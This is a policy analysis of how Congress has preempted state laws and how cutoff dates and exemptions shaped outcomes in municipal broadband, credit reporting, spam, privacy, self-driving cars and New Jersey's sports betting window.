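
In 2015 the FCC granted Wilson's request to override the state's limits on its service area, and the city extended its network to Pinetops, a small town in the next county. The following year the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the FCC had no power to do this. Wilson then served Pinetops for free for a time, since the state law restricted only sales. In 2017 the legislature let the city keep serving the town, but only until a private company offered a comparable connection.

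The exemption let the other networks keep operating, but they had more trouble with money than with the limits on their service areas. Salisbury's fiber service signed up too few customers to cover its debts, and in 2018 the city's voters approved a lease to a private operator. The towns of Davidson and Mooresville sold their cable system to a private company the next year.

### Petitions, temporary exemptions and open windows

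The value of a petition clause to a state depends on who bears the burden of proof. The states that petitioned to keep regulating mobile phone service had to justify an exception to an agency that considered state regulation a burden on competition, and the court deferred to that agency. If Congress had made the FCC prove that a state's rules were harmful, the same inconclusive evidence might have saved those rules. State legislatures should therefore treat a petition clause in a federal bill mainly as a delay, unless the bill also puts the burden of proof on those who want the state law gone.

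The internet tax exemption did much better, even though it was temporary from the start. Supporters of the ban needed a new law every few years to extend it, which let the taxing states bargain repeatedly for their exemption. Once the ban became permanent, those states lost that leverage, and their exemption ended when its final extension expired. A temporary exemption is therefore more likely to last when the ban is temporary too.

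The evidence on open windows is weaker. Of the three cases, only Pennsylvania had a true open window, and the slow response there may reflect the difficulty of building a network more than a lack of interest. A government that only needs to pass a statute could respond much faster.

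## What did cutoff dates and exemptions do in credit reporting and privacy?

In credit reporting, the most important deadline was for Congress. A 1996 federal ceiling on state rules was due to weaken on January 1, 2004, so the businesses that relied on it needed a new law before then. A strict California spam law was due to take effect the same day, but Congress overrode it two weeks earlier. Congress has since considered replacing the general privacy laws that 23 states now have, but it has not agreed on a law to do so.

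### The 1996 exemptions

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 originally displaced only state laws that were inconsistent with it. In 1996 Congress gave people new rights to accurate credit files. In exchange, as the advocacy group Consumer Reports recounts, it temporarily barred states from passing stronger protections in a few areas. A later guide by Consumer Reports (2013) counts seven of them. The exemptions in the U.S. Code differ from one subject to the next:

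| Subject | State laws Congress exempted in 1996 |
|---|---|
| Using credit files to choose people for unsolicited offers | None |
| Notices that must come with those offers | None |
| Notices to people refused credit because of their files | None |
| Time limits for handling disputes | Any law in effect on September 30, 1996 |
| Contents of credit reports | Any law in effect on September 30, 1996 |
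| Duties of lenders and others who supply information | One provision each from Massachusetts and California |
| Sharing information among affiliated companies | Parts of one Vermont section |

The Massachusetts and California provisions forbid lenders from reporting information that they know, or should know, is wrong. Vermont's requires a person's consent before anyone obtains that person's credit report. Congress preserved the versions of all three that were in effect on September 30, 1996.

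An exemption that names a specific provision can leave the status of the rest of the statute unclear. Congress listed the part of the California section that sets the duty but not the parts that let consumers sue over violations. A federal district court concluded that consumers could not sue, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Gorman v. Wolpoff & Abramson* (2009), reasoning that a right to sue only enforces the duty and does not add a new requirement.

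An exemption by date causes a different problem, because it leaves state laws passed after the cutoff open to challenge. In 2019 Maine restricted the reporting of medical debt and of debts that result from economic abuse. A credit industry association sued, arguing that Congress had preempted state law on the whole subject of what credit reports contain. A district court agreed, but in *Consumer Data Industry Association v. Frey* (2022) the First Circuit held that the preemption covers only the particular matters that the federal provision regulates. Maine would not have needed this narrower reading if it had passed the same law in 1995, before the cutoff.

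### The deadline of January 1, 2004

The 1996 sunset worked almost like a grandfather clause in reverse, because it would have helped only states that legislated after the sunset date. A state gained nothing by acting early. California passed a financial privacy law in August 2003 that let customers stop banks from sharing some information with affiliated companies, which was too early to benefit from the sunset. The Ninth Circuit later held that the federal act preempted the California law's limits on affiliates' sharing of credit report information.

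The deadline did push industry to act. In June 2003 the mortgage industry warned Congress that a lapse could make credit tighter and more expensive (Inside Mortgage Finance, *Industry, Consumer Groups Clash Over Extension of FCRA Provisions*, 2003). That September, the Congressional Research Service (2003) listed three options: let the provisions expire, renew some or all for a set time, or make some or all permanent.

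Congress made all seven permanent in the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act (FACT Act), which the president signed on December 4, 2003. FindLaw's *New Law Extends Fair Credit Reporting Act Preemption* attributes the act to the provisions' scheduled expiry. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission then quickly issued joint rules that put the new preemption provisions into effect on December 31, one day before the old ones expired (Federal Reserve Board, 2003).

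The sunset gave consumer groups more bargaining power than usual because they would have gained if Congress had done nothing. Industry had to accept new consumer rights to get its bill. The *Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003* includes free credit reports, disclosure of credit scores and rules on the disposal of credit records. It also lets people opt out of marketing based on information that a company gets from an affiliate. Consumer Reports still called the permanent preemption "the biggest loss for consumers" in the act. Without a sunset, consumer groups could not use the same bargaining position again.

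The act also extended the federal ceiling to more subjects but exempted some state laws as they stood on December 4, 2003. Congress gave people nationwide one free credit report a year but let seven states keep their existing free-report laws, including Georgia's, which provided two. It also preserved certain California and Colorado provisions on the disclosure of credit scores.

For identity theft, Congress used narrower preemption instead of a list of exempt state laws. It barred state rules only on the conduct that specific federal provisions require. States can still enforce other identity theft laws and pass new ones, unless those laws are inconsistent with the federal act. This was more useful to states than a place on the list, since they could not expand a listed law.

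### California's spam law

California lost a similar contest with Congress in the same weeks. On September 23, 2003, Governor Gray Davis signed SB 186, an opt-in law that banned unsolicited commercial email to or from California unless the recipient had agreed to it or already did business with the sender. Recipients could sue for $1,000 a message. The law was to take effect on January 1, 2004.

The Senate passed a weaker national bill on October 22 by 97 votes to 0. President George W. Bush signed the final version, the CAN-SPAM Act, on December 16, and it took effect on the day SB 186 was due to begin. The act let companies email people until they opted out. It also superseded any state law that "expressly regulates the use of electronic mail to send commercial messages", except for rules against falsity or deception, so SB 186's opt-in rule never took effect.

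The act had no grandfather clause. If Congress had exempted laws "enacted" by the day of signing, SB 186 would have survived, and California would have had a stricter spam rule than almost any other state. Exempting laws "in effect" that day would not have saved SB 186, which had not yet taken effect because the state had given companies three months to prepare.

California's law probably added urgency, since the Senate voted a month after Davis signed it. But the Senate bill dated from April 2003, and dozens of states had spam laws by then. Congress also had a reason for a national rule that did not depend on California's law. It complained in the act's findings that an email address does not reveal where its owner lives, so a law-abiding sender could not tell which state's rules applied.

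The exception for deception protects new state laws as well as old ones, but courts have disagreed about its limits. The Fourth Circuit in 2006 and the Ninth Circuit in 2009 read it narrowly and rejected claims under Oklahoma and Washington laws over inaccurate or incomplete sender information. In 2011, a California appeals court read it more broadly and allowed claims under a part of California's spam law that was not preempted, without requiring proof of every element of fraud.

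### How far should Congress displace state privacy law?

Paul Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Preemption and Privacy* (2009) that Congress should not pass one general privacy law that overrides state law. Schwartz's two main reasons were that states could no longer experiment and that the federal law would become outdated because Congress would be slow to revise it. Schwartz was more favorable to federal laws for particular sectors, which can consolidate rules that states have already tried.

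Patricia Bellia of Notre Dame Law School replied in *Federalization in Information Privacy Law* (2009) that this history overstated the states' role. Federal statutes and court decisions had also shaped the field, so she did not think Schwartz's account of state experimentation could settle how to divide authority between Congress and the states.

Credit reporting gives each of them some support. Free annual reports began in a few states, and Congress then extended them to the whole country. The security freeze, which lets people block access to their credit files, spread in a similar way. California created it in a 2001 law, and other states copied it. In 2018, after a breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed the data of more than 140 million people, Congress made freezes free nationwide and preempted state rules on them. The states came up with the idea, as Schwartz would expect, but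 people in states without good freeze laws needed Congress to act. Congress did so 17 years after California's law, which fits Schwartz's worry about slow revision.

### Which state laws would a federal privacy act save?

The general law that Schwartz opposed came closest to passing in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) would have limited the data that companies could collect and let people see, correct and delete their data. In July the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53 to 2, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022).

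The committee's text, as published by the U.S. Congress (2022), would have barred states from adopting or keeping any law "covered by the provisions of this Act", with 19 exceptions. Most exceptions covered subjects rather than particular statutes. Those subjects included civil rights, employee and student privacy, data breach notices, medical records and facial recognition. A state could have kept its old laws on those subjects and passed new ones.

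Two of the exceptions named specific state laws. The first protected two Illinois statutes, one on genetic information and one on biometrics such as fingerprints and face scans. The biometric law, passed in 2008, lets people sue companies that collect this data without their written consent, and has led to very large settlements. The second exception protected section 1798.150 of California's Civil Code, which lets people sue when a company's poor security leads to a breach of their data.

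Congress would have preserved California's section only "as amended on November 3, 2020", the day voters approved changes to it, so the exception would not have covered later amendments. The Illinois exception had no date, and a court could have read that difference as permission for Illinois to keep amending its laws. Illinois amended its biometric law in 2024 to limit the damages each person can collect.

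The bill had no general exemption for older privacy laws. Five states had passed comprehensive privacy laws, which cover most businesses and most kinds of personal data. The bill would have displaced nearly all of the provisions in these laws, leaving only the parts that fell under one of its 19 exceptions. California would also have kept its privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), but as an enforcer of the federal law.

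#### California's objections

The California Privacy Protection Agency's board still voted unanimously on July 28, 2022, to oppose the bill and to support only a federal law that set a "true floor" (CPPA, 2022). The agency's letter to House leaders called the bill "substantively weaker" than California's law and a "false choice", as quoted in Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency opposes federal privacy bill* (2022).

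In a July 2022 memo, summarized in the National Law Review's *California Privacy Protection Agency Issues Memo* (2022), the agency also warned that preemption would remove a protection voters had written into state law. Under the 2020 ballot measure, the legislature may amend the privacy law only to further its purpose of protecting consumers. With preemption, Congress could weaken privacy protections that the California legislature cannot.

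IAPP's *State attorneys general oppose preemption* (2022) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and ten other attorneys general asked the committee to reconsider. California had unusual influence over the outcome because the House Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, represented San Francisco. In September 2022 Pelosi said that the bill did not guarantee the same protections as California law, and the House never voted on it. According to the CPPA (2023), Governor Gavin Newsom, Bonta and the agency wrote to Congress again in February 2023 in case lawmakers revived the bill.

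#### The bills of 2024 and 2026

The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, sponsored by the Republican chair of the House committee and the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, dropped the exemption for Illinois's biometric law. It would instead have let people sue under the federal act over biometric violations in Illinois and collect the damages that Illinois law had set as of January 1, 2024. This cutoff applied only to the remedy, and it was backdated, since the sponsors published their draft in April. The bill treated damages in California data-breach suits similarly. The House committee canceled its vote on the bill in June.

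House Republicans introduced the current bill, the SECURE Data Act, on April 21, 2026. It would displace any state law or provision that "relates to" its own provisions. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*, expect it to preempt state consumer privacy laws, registries of data brokers (companies that trade in personal data), and possibly some sector-specific laws. The law firm Finnegan (2026) lists Illinois's biometric law and Washington's health data law among those at risk.

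"Relates to" is an open-ended test. Congress used almost the same phrase in ERISA, the employee benefits law, and the Supreme Court has spent decades trying to limit the phrase's reach. The 2022 bill named Illinois's statute in its text, but under this one the state would probably have to litigate.

States without comprehensive privacy laws have objected too. Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reports that Hawaii's Office of Consumer Protection opposes the bill because a ceiling would keep the legislature from passing stronger protections as risks change. A grandfather clause would not resolve this objection, since Hawaii has no such law to exempt.

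The bill is unlikely to pass soon. At a June hearing, Republicans called for one national standard while Democrats defended stronger state laws (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan in September that the chance of a comprehensive law this year was "vanishingly small".

### Do state privacy laws follow federal bills?

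State laws spread quickly while these bills were introduced and failed. The counts below come from IAPP's *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report* (2024), its successor by Fazlioglu (2025), *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report 2025*, and, for 2026, the CCIA (2026), a technology trade association.

| Year | New comprehensive laws | States with one at year's end | Main federal privacy bill |
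|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 2019 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 2020 | 1 (California again) | 1 | None |
| 2021 | 2 | 3 | None |
| 2022 | 2 | 5 | ADPPA, approved in committee in July |
| 2023 | 7 | 12 | None |
| 2024 | 7 | 19 | American Privacy Rights Act, published in April |
| 2025 | 0 | 19 | None |
| 2026, to mid-November | 4 | 23 | SECURE Data Act, introduced in April |

The last column lists only bills that got serious attention, because members of Congress introduce privacy bills every year. Some trackers count one more state, probably because they include Florida's narrower law, which IAPP leaves out.

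A rush to beat a cutoff probably does not explain this growth. The 2022 and 2024 federal bills would have exempted only particular laws or subjects from preemption, so a state could not have protected a new comprehensive law by passing it quickly. The timing also gives little evidence that the prospect of preemption deterred states. Both state laws of 2022 passed before the ADPPA's sponsors released their draft in June. In 2024, Nebraska, Maryland and Minnesota enacted privacy laws in the seven weeks after the federal draft appeared, and Rhode Island followed in late June. In 2025, when no major federal privacy bill was pending, no new state passed a law.

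IAPP counted 59 state privacy bills in both 2022 and 2023, so legislators were already just as active before the ADPPA failed. The rise from two laws in 2022 to seven in 2023 therefore doesn't show that states had been waiting for it to fail. Two of the seven states, Texas and Montana, had no regular session in 2022.

Years of legislative effort explain more of the state privacy laws than a race to beat federal preemption does. Maryland's legislators considered data privacy bills in 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023 before they passed a law in 2024, as IAPP's *Retrospective 2024 in comprehensive state data privacy law* recounts. Oklahoma's law took seven years, and the governor signed it a month before the SECURE Data Act appeared, according to Perkins Coie's *Oklahoma and Alabama Headline Busy Spring Privacy Legislation* (2026). Vermont's governor vetoed a 2024 bill, partly to keep the state from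 becoming "a national outlier", and a law passed only this year.

States also copied one another, which made each law easier to write. *Anatomy of State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2024) describes each new statute as building on earlier ones. Many follow a bill that Washington State's legislature never passed. California was the exception, since it wrote its 2018 law in about a week to head off a ballot initiative. Copying may also explain why the spread of these laws slowed. The states most willing to adopt the common model had done so by 2024, and legislators elsewhere had harder disputes to settle. Eight states amended their existing laws in 2025.

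Federal bills did influence state laws. IAPP found provisions in the Maryland and Minnesota laws of 2024 that resemble parts of the American Privacy Rights Act. Maryland's legislature finished its session the day after the draft of that act came out, so it more likely borrowed from the ADPPA, an earlier failed bill that the 2024 draft resembled.

State laws also influence Congress. The CCIA argues that 23 differing laws raise costs and calls for a national framework, and such industry pressure could make preemption more likely. But each new law also gives that state's members of Congress something to defend. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that some earlier bills failed partly because lawmakers from California and other states opposed preempting their own laws. In 2022 Congress could try to win over two states by exempting their laws by name, but similar exemptions for 23 states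 would leave little of the national standard that businesses want.

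## What did states do about self-driving cars while Congress debated preemption?

Congress considered exempting a few state laws by name in the privacy debate, but it offered no such protection when it took up self-driving cars in 2017. The House passed a bill that would have overridden state rules on the design of these cars, including rules already in force, and a Senate committee approved a similar one. Neither became law, and states kept passing their own laws, most of them favorable to the industry.

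### Who regulates the car and who regulates the driver

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles, covering equipment such as brakes and airbags. States license drivers, register and inspect cars, write traffic laws and require insurance. Self-driving software blurs this division, because a rule about how the software must react to a pedestrian concerns both how the vehicle is designed and how it drives.

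Federal vehicle safety law has its own preemption clause, which Duke University (2021) annotates. Where a federal standard is in effect, a state may "prescribe or continue in effect" a standard on the same aspect of performance only if it is identical to the federal one. Older state standards get no exemption, and no state has a special position like California's on car emissions. According to FindLaw's *Relationship to other laws*, a carmaker that complies with a federal standard can still be liable at common law, although the plaintiff in *Geier* lost.

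The preemption clause applies only once NHTSA has issued a standard. NHTSA had none for automated driving, so states could regulate even the design of the software. Nearly half of them passed laws on some aspect of self-driving cars while Congress debated preemption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment*.

### The first state laws

In 2011 Nevada became the first state to authorize self-driving cars. Its law required the Department of Motor Vehicles to write regulations and create a special driver's license endorsement. Florida and California followed in 2012. Dartmouth's Rockefeller Center counted 26 bills enacted in nine states and the District of Columbia by January 2017. Stinnesbeck (2017), in *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles*, counted 21 states with laws in November 2017. The two counts may define self-driving laws differently,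 but the number of states with one appears to have roughly doubled in a year.

Most of these laws did little to restrict the industry. Companies could generally operate freely in states with no law on the subject, so a statute mainly gave them legal certainty and attached some conditions. A 2017 Nevada law allowed fully autonomous vehicles on the state's highways if they could stop safely on their own after a failure. It also required companies to report certain crashes during testing.

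The same law stopped Nevada's cities and counties from imposing any "tax, fee or other requirement" on self-driving cars, as the digest to the Nevada Legislature's *AB69* (2017) explains. Texas also barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars that year. Some of the states that Congress proposed to preempt were therefore preempting their own cities. In 2018, California's legislature instead authorized San Francisco to tax rides in self-driving cars.

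By September 2019 at least 27 states allowed testing or operation of self-driving cars on public roads, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Automated Vehicles & State Law Enforcement* (2019). States that set an insurance minimum for testing typically required $5 million. At least 13 states had rules on what must happen after a crash, but only three were known to require testers to give police and firefighters instructions for dealing with the cars.

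### Did either federal bill save existing state laws?

The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote on September 6, 2017. The bill, printed in the Congressional Record as *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research in Vehicle Evolution Act* (2017), provided that no state or city could "maintain, enforce, prescribe, or continue in effect" a law on the design, construction or performance of highly automated vehicles unless the law was identical to a federal standard. Because the ban covered maintaining laws and continuing them in effect, it would have ended existing laws as well as blocked new ones. The bill had no cutoff date and named no state's law.

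Instead, it would have let states keep old laws and pass new ones on registration, licensing, insurance, law enforcement, crash investigations, inspections, congestion and traffic, unless those laws were "an unreasonable restriction" on a vehicle's design, construction or performance. A court would probably have had to decide whether California's permit system counted as licensing or as a restriction on design.

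The bill also gave NHTSA 24 months to require safety assessments from companies, and it barred the agency from delaying testing or deployment to review them. The ban on state design rules did not depend on the assessments or their review, so states could have lost their rules years before a federal standard replaced them.

The U.S. Senate's *AV START Act* (2017) began with the same wording, but the Commerce Committee rewrote it on October 4, 2017. Under the committee's version, states could not "adopt, maintain, or enforce" a law on design, construction or performance in any subject that companies had to cover in a federal safety report (Eno Center for Transportation, *Comparative Print of Text of S. 1885, AV START Act*, 2018). It did not exempt laws passed before a certain date, so it would have ended existing laws on those subjects too.

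The ban was to lapse for each subject once a federal standard on it took effect. This would have returned little power to the states, because the older preemption clause would then have applied, and it allows only state standards identical to the federal one.

The committee also dropped the House's list of protected subjects, except for the sale and repair of vehicles. Smith (2017), in *The Senate's automated driving bill could squash state authority*, called the House's preemption "modest" but warned that the Senate's could displace many of the states' usual road safety functions. The danger came partly from the word "performance", which can describe how a car drives as well as how a company builds it.

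### Why the Senate bill stalled

State officials had objected from the start. The National Conference of State Legislatures joined governors, highway officials and motor vehicle administrators in two letters while the bill was moving through the House (NCSL, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicle Bill Expanding Federal Pre-emption*, 2017). After the Senate committee voted, Beth Osborne of the advocacy group Transportation for America said the process had been "too rushed" and that the bill threatened cities' and states' ability to regulate their own roads (T4America, 2017).

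The Bipartisan Policy Center's *What's Happening with Autonomous Vehicle Policy?* reports that several Democrats on the committee were also skeptical. Their doubts mattered because the sponsors hoped to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. In March 2018 five Democratic senators, including Dianne Feinstein and Richard Blumenthal, wrote in a letter that they did not want Congress to preempt state safety rules indefinitely if NHTSA never wrote its own. Days later, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

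The sponsors' staff tried to meet the objections in a draft of December 3, 2018. *Summary of Safety Improvements & Additional Edits* (2018) lists the changes. The draft clarified that "performance" did not include compliance with traffic laws. It also removed wording that made the protection of lawsuits subject to the preemption clause. Under the draft, people injured by a self-driving car could not be held to an earlier agreement to arbitrate, at least until a federal standard covered the part of the car at issue.

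These concessions protected the states' traditional powers and access to court for injured people, but did not protect existing state laws on design. The Senate never voted on the draft, and the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2019. A 2021 version of the House bill, in the U.S. Congress archive, kept nearly the same list of protected subjects and also failed.

### A rush or a pause?

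Neither bill rewarded early laws, so states had no reason to hurry and some reason to wait. The counts below come from the National Conference of State Legislatures, some as reported in Low (2018), Route Fifty's *Self-driving cars aren't here yet, but states are getting the rules ready* (2024) and Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules* (2025).

| Year | States that considered bills | What passed |
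|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20 | No comparable count |
| 2017 | 33 | No comparable count |
| 2018 | 35 | 20 bills in 16 states |
| 2019, to September | 31 | 22 bills in 14 states |
| 2024 | No comparable count | Laws in five states and D.C. |
| 2025, to August | 25 | Laws in four states and D.C. |

The House bill did not prompt the jump in 2017. Members introduced it in late July, after most legislatures had adjourned, and Nevada and Texas had passed their laws by June. 2017 was also a year when the legislatures that meet every other year were in session.

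The figures for 2018 don't show a clear pause either. Slightly more states considered bills than in 2017, even though the Senate bill had its best chance that year and Texas, Nevada, Montana and North Dakota held no regular sessions. California finished its rules for driverless cars in early 2018 and began taking applications that spring, although both federal bills put parts of those rules at risk.

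The content of the laws is somewhat better evidence of a pause. Driverless Revolution (2019), a blog that follows state legislation, reported a slowdown and attributed it partly to the expectation of federal action. It found that legislators had turned to laws that ordered studies or allowed truck platooning, in which trucks follow each other closely under electronic control.

The popularity of platooning laws fits this explanation, because neither federal bill covered heavy trucks. Legislators may have stayed active where Congress wasn't threatening preemption and held back elsewhere. But the blog also credits trucking industry lobbying for the platooning laws. States had other reasons to hold back, too, since the Tempe crash encouraged caution and the most interested states had already passed their main laws by 2018.

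If the threat of preemption had held back many laws, states should have passed them after the Senate bill died. By September 2019, states had passed only two more bills than in 2018, even though more legislatures met that year. They passed about 20 percent of the bills they considered, up from 14 percent in 2018, which could mean that the threat had eased somewhat or that there were fewer weak bills. The threat may have changed which laws states passed in 2018 more than how many.

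Permissive laws help explain why the threat was so weak. A state that mostly wants to attract companies loses little if Congress bars strict design rules. States that had required companies to ask permission, above all California, had the most to lose.

### California's permits and Arizona's light rules

California required companies to get a DMV permit for testing, report collisions, and file yearly reports on disengagements, when the software gave up control or the test driver took over. Arizona required much less. Governor Doug Ducey's executive order of August 2015 directed state agencies to support testing and created an oversight committee.

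Companies could choose between the two. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco without a permit, and the DMV revoked its cars' registrations. Ducey invited the company to Arizona. Fifteen months later, after the Tempe crash, he suspended Uber's testing. The National Transportation Safety Board later listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors, along with a distracted test driver and Uber's poor safety practices.

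A single death can't measure the risk of either state's system or show that California's rules were safer, and Phoenix's wide, dry streets are easier to drive than San Francisco's. Waymo, a sister company of Google, also tested in Arizona under the light rules and built one of the first driverless taxi services there. California did not let it run cars without a driver on public roads until October 2018.

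The permits gave California more control when something went wrong. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said one reason was that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars in other states too, so California's decision also protected people in places with lighter rules.

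California's yearly disengagement reports could not show whose software was safer, because companies drove different routes and made their own judgments about which disengagements to count. A company could improve its number by testing on easy roads. Collision reports were more informative, but Arizona had no equivalent to compare them with. States could have learned much from their different rules only if the permissive states had also collected data.

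In 2021, NHTSA filled part of this gap by ordering companies to report crashes nationwide. The states' varied rules had shown that crash reports were workable and useful, but only a federal order made them comparable.

### The federal bills of 2026

The main current bill is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which Representative Bob Latta introduced on February 5. Unlike the 2017 bills, it covers trucks as well as cars. It would require companies to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that their system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

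The preemption clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) reuses the 2017 wording, "maintain, enforce, prescribe, or continue in effect", so existing state laws would again get no exemption for having come first. The 2017 bill targeted every state law on design, but this one targets two kinds of law. A state could not prohibit, "in whole or in part", the sale or introduction into commerce of a vehicle that has a safety case, or require companies to report covered crashes to it.

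The phrase "in whole or in part" might cover a state permit that limits where or when a car can operate, though a state would argue that the permit regulates use, not sale. The list of protected subjects includes traffic laws, registration, insurance and inspections, but no longer includes licensing or crash investigations, which were on the 2017 list.

Read literally, the bill's limit on crash reports would let California demand reports on minor collisions but not on deaths. The limit applies to covered crashes, which are serious ones, such as those that kill someone, send a person to the hospital or set off an airbag. In return for the limit, states would get access to a federal database, but they would have to keep confidential business information secret. The bill does not ban disengagement reports, so the less useful of California's two data sources seems more likely to survive.

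A House panel approved the bill 12 to 11 in February, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Representative Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had worked on it with Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. Preemption was one of the points in dispute. Representative Gus Bilirakis has offered a substitute text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), so the bill's final wording may change.

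Legislation on driverless trucks has advanced further. In May the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a highway funding bill. According to Peters, Fischer and Little's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026), the bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for driverless trucks and require a human on board when they carry hazardous materials. It would also confirm that the existing preemption rule for truck safety covers driverless trucks. Under that rule, the department reviews state laws and can block a stricter one that has no safety benefit or unreasonably burdens commerce. Older state laws get no exemption, but the department does review them on their merits.

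The U.S. House of Representatives' *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025) would, without that review, preempt state laws requiring a human occupant in a driverless truck. Peters and colleagues reported that, as of mid-June, the House Energy and Commerce Committee had no bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act, and the Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly working on its own bill for cars and trucks.

### New rules in states and cities

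States do not welcome self-driving cars as uniformly as they did in 2017. Texas, which had barred its cities from regulating the cars, now requires companies to get state authorization before they operate without a human driver. The ABC13 Houston report *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) came after a Waymo car tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane in March and another drove into floodwater in April. A Texas permit is easier to get than a California one, but the two states' rules have become more similar.

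Since July 2026, a 2024 California law has let police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. In other states, unions have blocked the kind of permissive laws that once passed easily. This year the Teamsters, who represent many drivers, helped defeat bills to allow driverless vehicles in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington, according to Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills*. These defeats would look like a lull in a yearly count of state laws, but they had little to do with Congress.

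The newest dispute is over autonomous trucks. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, describes public wariness and lawsuits as companies move from testing to regular service.

San Francisco has turned to Washington for help with robotaxis because California lets state agencies, not cities, decide which ones may operate. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) links the city's appeal to traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during power outages. City leaders support a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin that would set national standards to keep self-driving cars from obstructing emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). Those standards could give the city protection that the state has not let it adopt itself.

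NHTSA may displace the state rules before Congress does. The Trump administration is developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). If NHTSA issues them as motor vehicle safety standards, the existing preemption clause will void any state standard that covers the same aspect of performance but is not identical, no matter when the state adopted it.

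## When a date was known in advance, did governments race to beat it?

The self-driving car bills offered states no reward for acting early, so they can't show whether one would have worked. The federal sports-betting ban of 1992 is a better test, because it gave New Jersey a year to legalize betting in Atlantic City's casinos. The casinos spent heavily to persuade the legislature, but it did not act in time. There is little other direct evidence, partly because legislators usually choose dates that have already passed.

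### New Jersey's year to legalize sports betting

Bill Bradley, a U.S. senator from New Jersey and former New York Knicks player, first wanted to ban sports betting in every state. He told Brennan (2011), in *Man behind sports betting ban stands his ground*, that this proved impractical because four states already had some form of sports betting and their eight senators would have fought the bill.

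The U.S. *Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act* (1992) exempted existing sports betting through two backdated cutoffs. A state could keep any betting scheme it had run between January 1, 1976 and August 31, 1990. It could also keep a scheme that its statutes authorized on October 2, 1991, if some sports betting had taken place there under state law in the previous two years. Nevada, Oregon, Delaware and Montana qualified. The president signed the act on October 28, 1992, more than a year after the later cutoff, so no other state could still act to meet either one.

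A third exemption covered casinos in any municipality where the law authorized sports betting by January 1, 1994, a year after the ban took effect. Casinos had to have operated there throughout the ten years before the ban took effect, under state rules that applied to that municipality alone. The act does not mention New Jersey, but only Atlantic City met these conditions, according to Legal Sports Report's *Sports Betting Myth Busters*, which traces the provision to Representative William Hughes, whose district included the city. *Son of the City*, a Stockton University book about the state senator Bill Gormley, credits another New Jersey politician, Robert Torricelli. Hughes told the House that the bill simply let New Jersey's voters decide the issue.

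New Jersey had plenty of warning. A version of the bill pending in late 1991 would have given the state two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Betting Bill Hard to Understand*. The president signed the final act 14 months before its deadline of January 1, 1994.

The state constitution made that time much shorter in practice, because New Jersey could not allow a new kind of gambling without a statewide vote. The proposed amendment, printed in the New Jersey Senate Judiciary Committee's *Public Hearing before Senate Judiciary Committee, Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 103* (1993), had to go to voters at the first general election more than three months after the legislature approved it. The 1992 election came six days after the president signed the act, so November 1993 was the only election left. The legislature had to approve an amendment by about the start of August, and Senator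 Louis Bassano did not introduce the 1993 amendment until March 22.

The casinos did hurry, and their association spent more than $2 million on advertising, lobbying and a postcard campaign aimed at the state's 800,000 senior citizens, whose benefits casino taxes helped fund, according to *Tom Carver Father of Sports Betting in New Jersey* in the casino trade publication GGB News. The professional leagues and the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) lobbied against the amendment, and famous coaches telephoned legislators. Gormley, who represented Atlantic City, lobbied on the Senate floor for three hours, and the Senate passed the amendment. The 1993 amendment then died in an Assembly committee, as a similar effort had in 1992 after passing the Senate.

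Several people involved blamed the governor's race, in which the Republican Christie Whitman was challenging the Democratic governor, Jim Florio. The Assembly speaker, Chuck Haytaian, was also a Republican. If sports betting was on the ballot, the casinos would pay to turn out voters in the cities, which leaned Democratic. Gormley, also a Republican, later agreed that Haytaian had read the politics correctly, and Whitman won by about one percentage point. But the leagues' opposition might have been enough without the election. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two legislators to push to allow sports betting* (2004) lists only the leagues, the NCAA and Bradley as opponents of the failed bill. Voters also might not have approved the amendment. GGB News reports that polls favored it, while a lobbyist for the National Basketball Association told Brennan that polls showed a majority opposed.

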